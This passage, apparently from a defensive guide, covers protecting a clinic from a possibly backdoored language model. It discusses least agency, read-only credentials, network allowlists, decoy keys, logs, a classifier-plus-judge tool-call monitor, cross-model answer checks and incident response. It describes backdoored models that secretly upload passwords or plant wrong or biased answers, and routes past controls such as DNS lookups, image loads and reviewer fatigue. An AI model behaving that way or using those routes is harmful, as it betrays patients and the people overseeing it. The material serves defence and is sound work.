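| No secrets within reach | Stolen passwords and keys | Stolen patient data |
| Approved network addresses | Uploads to an attacker's server | Data in a letter that staff send |
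| Human approval | Deletions and odd messages, if the reviewer notices them | Much of what a busy reviewer sees |
| Decoy credentials | None, but they reveal stolen passwords | Theft of anything else |
| Logs of actions | None, but they show what the model did | Anything nobody looks for |

### Fewer tools

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes software security guidance, recommends a principle it calls "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes this as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks.

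Many jobs that seem to need an agent can be done without one. At the clinic, an ordinary program could fetch a patient's notes and the official information on a drug, put both into the prompt and show the model's answer to the doctor. The model couldn't run commands or contact websites, so neither SilentCall nor the attack by Zhang and Pei would work.

To prevent a model from running commands, the user has to remove the tool that runs them, because telling the model not to use it may have no effect. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, an October 2026 study from the software company JFrog, Haryati and Zychlinski describe a model they trained to steal a secret when it could run commands. The model never attempted the theft when it had no tool for running commands, but when it had one, it made the attempt in all 20 trials in which the system prompt told it not to.

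Official advice is even stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The supplier's plan for the clinic clearly goes against this advice, because the agent can read every table of patient records.

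### Narrow credentials and no secrets

If the model must query a database, its account should be read-only and limited to the tables the job needs. Read-only access stops a payload that deletes a table, like the one Lin and colleagues tested, and a time limit on queries stops a payload that stalls the database. Each query should also run with the permissions of the person who asked, so that a receptionist can't get a doctor's files through the model. The Australian Signals Directorate advises checking permissions at every request instead of once at start-up, and using credentials that expire when the job ends.

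Read-only access still lets a backdoored model copy records. The clinic can limit this by replacing free-form queries with a few fixed ones, such as a list of one doctor's warfarin patients who have missed a blood test, and by capping how many records the account can open each day. If the clinic had 12,000 patients and the cap were 300 records a day, copying them all would take 40 days. That gives somebody time to notice, but the cap doesn't stop a thief who wants one particular file, because copying it takes only one query.

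Passwords and keys should stay out of the model's reach. In the prototype that *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes, the software that runs the tools holds the real credentials, and the model's context contains only decoys. The model outputs a query request, and the tool software adds the password. The paper does not consider a malicious model provider, but the protection still applies, because a model can't reveal a password it never received. It fails if the model can run commands on the machine that stores the passwords, so the tool software should run on a machine where the model can't run commands. SilentCall's command uploads environment variables, so those shouldn't contain passwords either.

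### An approved list for the network

The machine running the model should block all outgoing connections except those to approved addresses. Zhang and Pei acknowledge that strict allowlists like this reduce exposure to their attack.

The clinic could avoid outgoing connections by keeping a copy of the drug reference on its own server. If it needs the online version, the lookup tool should accept only a drug name and send it to one fixed site. The model might still put a patient's name in the search box. That would be a privacy breach, but the attacker wouldn't receive the name.

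Each address on the list needs some thought, because SilentCall uploads to an account on a widely used cloud storage service, and a list that approved the whole service would let the upload through. The chat window also shouldn't load images from web addresses in the model's answers, since loading an image is a network request. Haryati and Zychlinski found that a sandbox (a closed environment for running programs) could still leak a secret when its only network access was looking up internet names, so those lookups need an approved list too.

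### Approval by a person

Some actions are hard to undo, such as sending a letter or deleting a record. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval for them, and advises that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need it.

People review a model's requests for approval poorly when they have to do it often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that includes this check, and the testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working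 on their own projects. In ordinary use, however, people still approve 97% of requests.

The clinic should therefore ask for approval rarely, perhaps only before a letter goes out or a record changes. The request should show the action itself, such as the full letter and its recipient, because a backdoored model could describe the action misleadingly. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they review a few large decisions more carefully. But approving a plan does little to protect against a backdoored agent, which can leave the theft out of the plan.

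### Decoy credentials and logs

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that no legitimate task requires. Any attempt to use it raises an alarm, but by then the attacker already has whatever else the model sent.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys against AI agents that attacked a records system from outside. When the system exposed a real key, a small model exported the records in all 20 sessions. Either closing the leak or replacing the real key with a decoy reduced this to zero. The decoy also let the system identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In an earlier trial, another small model ignored decoys placed elsewhere and took the real key. A user should therefore remove the real secrets first and put decoys where a thief would look for secrets. SilentCall would pick up any decoy among the environment variables, because it uploads them all.

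Legitimate agents can also set off the alarm. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent had a valid key in its instructions but instead used the decoy it found, and the system locked it out. An alarm from inside the clinic could be a mistake of this kind, so a temporary block is a sensible first response. If someone uses the decoy from outside the clinic, a leak is much more likely.

Logs should come from the software that carries out the model's actions. SilentCall's replies never mention the upload. Questioning the model afterwards may not help either, since the model Haryati and Zychlinski trained disclosed nothing in ten trials. The clinic should record every query, outgoing request and letter on a machine where the model can't alter the log. Somebody also has to read the log, or at least set up alerts for blocked connections and unusually large queries.

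### A monitor for tool calls

Some agents have to run so many different commands that fixed queries are impractical. For these, Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor with two stages:

1. A small classifier with 66 million weights reads each tool call before it runs and labels it safe, warning or critical. This takes about 4 milliseconds.
2. A language model, the judge, reads the conversation behind each critical call and decides whether the user's request justifies it. The other calls go ahead.

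The monitor's test set contained 10,007 calls, 3,181 of them malicious. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate calls that the monitor flags.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | False positive rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With a judge of 2 billion weights | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
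| With a judge of 0.8 billion weights | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The researchers recommend the judge with 2 billion weights, which a user can run locally. The smallest judge missed two thefts that the classifier had flagged. In both cases the user was asking about credentials for the same cloud storage service, so the theft looked relevant. The researchers set the temperature to 0 because judging caught only 73% of the malicious calls in an earlier test at a temperature of 1.

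The monitor recognised 100% of the malicious calls across many different conversations, but they all carried the same payload, so its success against other payloads is unknown. The classifier had not seen this payload in training, which is encouraging, but uploading a machine's passwords is also unusually blatant.

An organisation whose agents make 2,000 legitimate calls a day would get about 35 false alarms (2,000 × 0.0173). At two minutes each, they would take more than an hour to review. The classifier alone would produce about 327. GPT-5-nano would reduce the number to about 13, but would require sending the conversations to an outside company, which a clinic may not be allowed to do. Even 35 a day could lead a reviewer to approve everything, as in Anthropic's experiment.

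The delay would probably be shorter in practice. Almost a third of the test calls were malicious, and all of those went to the judge. With only legitimate calls, about 16% would go to the judge, and the average delay would fall to roughly 200 milliseconds.

The clinic has less use for this monitor. The classifier's training examples were mostly commands, with some file operations and emails, so its error rates may not apply to patient queries. If the model can make only a few fixed queries, a simple rule that blocks everything else needs fewer resources and is more reliable.

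### Wrong answers

None of these controls stops a wrong medical or legal answer. The user wants the model to answer, so there is no suspicious action to block. Fogel and colleagues similarly note that sandboxes limit what code can do to a computer but don't address a backdoor that changes what the model writes.

It can help to compare the suspect model's answers with those of a second model that has a different base model and a different releaser. The second model is unlikely to react to the same trigger, so its answer will often contradict a planted one. A doctor or lawyer can then check the cases where the answers differ. Asking the suspect model again is much less useful, because the trigger is still in the question.

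Agreement between models, or between repeated answers from one model, is only weak evidence that an answer is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, did so more than 99% of the time. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked GPT-4.1 a set of hard science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

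The errors these older models shared were presumably ordinary mistakes, not planted ones. A second model that shares many of the first model's ordinary mistakes can still expose a planted answer, provided it doesn't share the backdoor. A different fine-tune of the same base model is a poor choice for this, because both could inherit a backdoor from the base.

Software can also compare the suspect model with a trusted one word by word. A defence called CleanGen finds words to which the suspect model gives a far higher probability than the trusted model does, and replaces them with the trusted model's own. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) tested CleanGen and a defence that retrains the suspect model. Both reduced planted bias, but they either made the model substantially less capable or needed a lot of computing. CleanGen might also remove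 some of a medical model's specialist knowledge, since a general model would give many correct medical terms a lower probability.

The same study found it easier to make a model hostile to a topic than favourable to it. A backdoor meant to benefit a drug company might therefore work better by criticising a rival's drug than by praising the company's own, so reviewers should look for both.

Expert review of random samples finds common errors but often misses rare ones. If one answer in 1,000 contains a planted error, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one. A clinic's doctors should also check any answer that would change a patient's treatment. They can check faster if the model quotes the passage in the notes that supports each claim. Quotations don't show what the model left out, however, so a lawyer who asks the model about a contract's risks still has to read the contract.

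A programmer should read and test a model's code before running it, because the code may be insecure. Prompt filters can be unreliable, so they shouldn't be the only defense against an attack.

### What to do on suspicion

A decoy alarm, a blocked upload or a series of wrong answers after the same phrase is reason enough to act. Any of these could have an innocent cause, but pausing the model costs little. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends preparing and testing a response plan in advance. For a downloaded model, the plan could be:

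1. Isolate the model. Disconnect its machine from the network and the database, but don't wipe it.
2. Keep the exact files, including the weights, any adapter, the tokenizer, the chat template and the settings. Record their hashes and the hub's version identifier, and save the logs and prompts. The releaser can delete or replace the files on the hub, so the user's copy may be the only evidence.
3. Replace every password and key that the model, its tools or its machine could reach. Do this from another machine, cancel the old ones, and check whether anyone has used them.
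4. Report the model to the hub, with the version identifier, the hashes and an example that reproduces the behaviour. Remove patients' details first. If other hubs have copies, report those too.
5. Check derived models. Stop using any fine-tune, merge or quantised copy made from the suspect model until someone has investigated it.

The clinic would also have to find out which records the model had processed and which letters it had drafted. It would need to ask a lawyer whether it must inform patients or a regulator. Doctors should recheck any treatment decisions that relied on the model's answers. If the supplier had fine-tuned the model on the clinic's own notes, the clinic should stop using that version too, since further training often leaves a backdoor in place.
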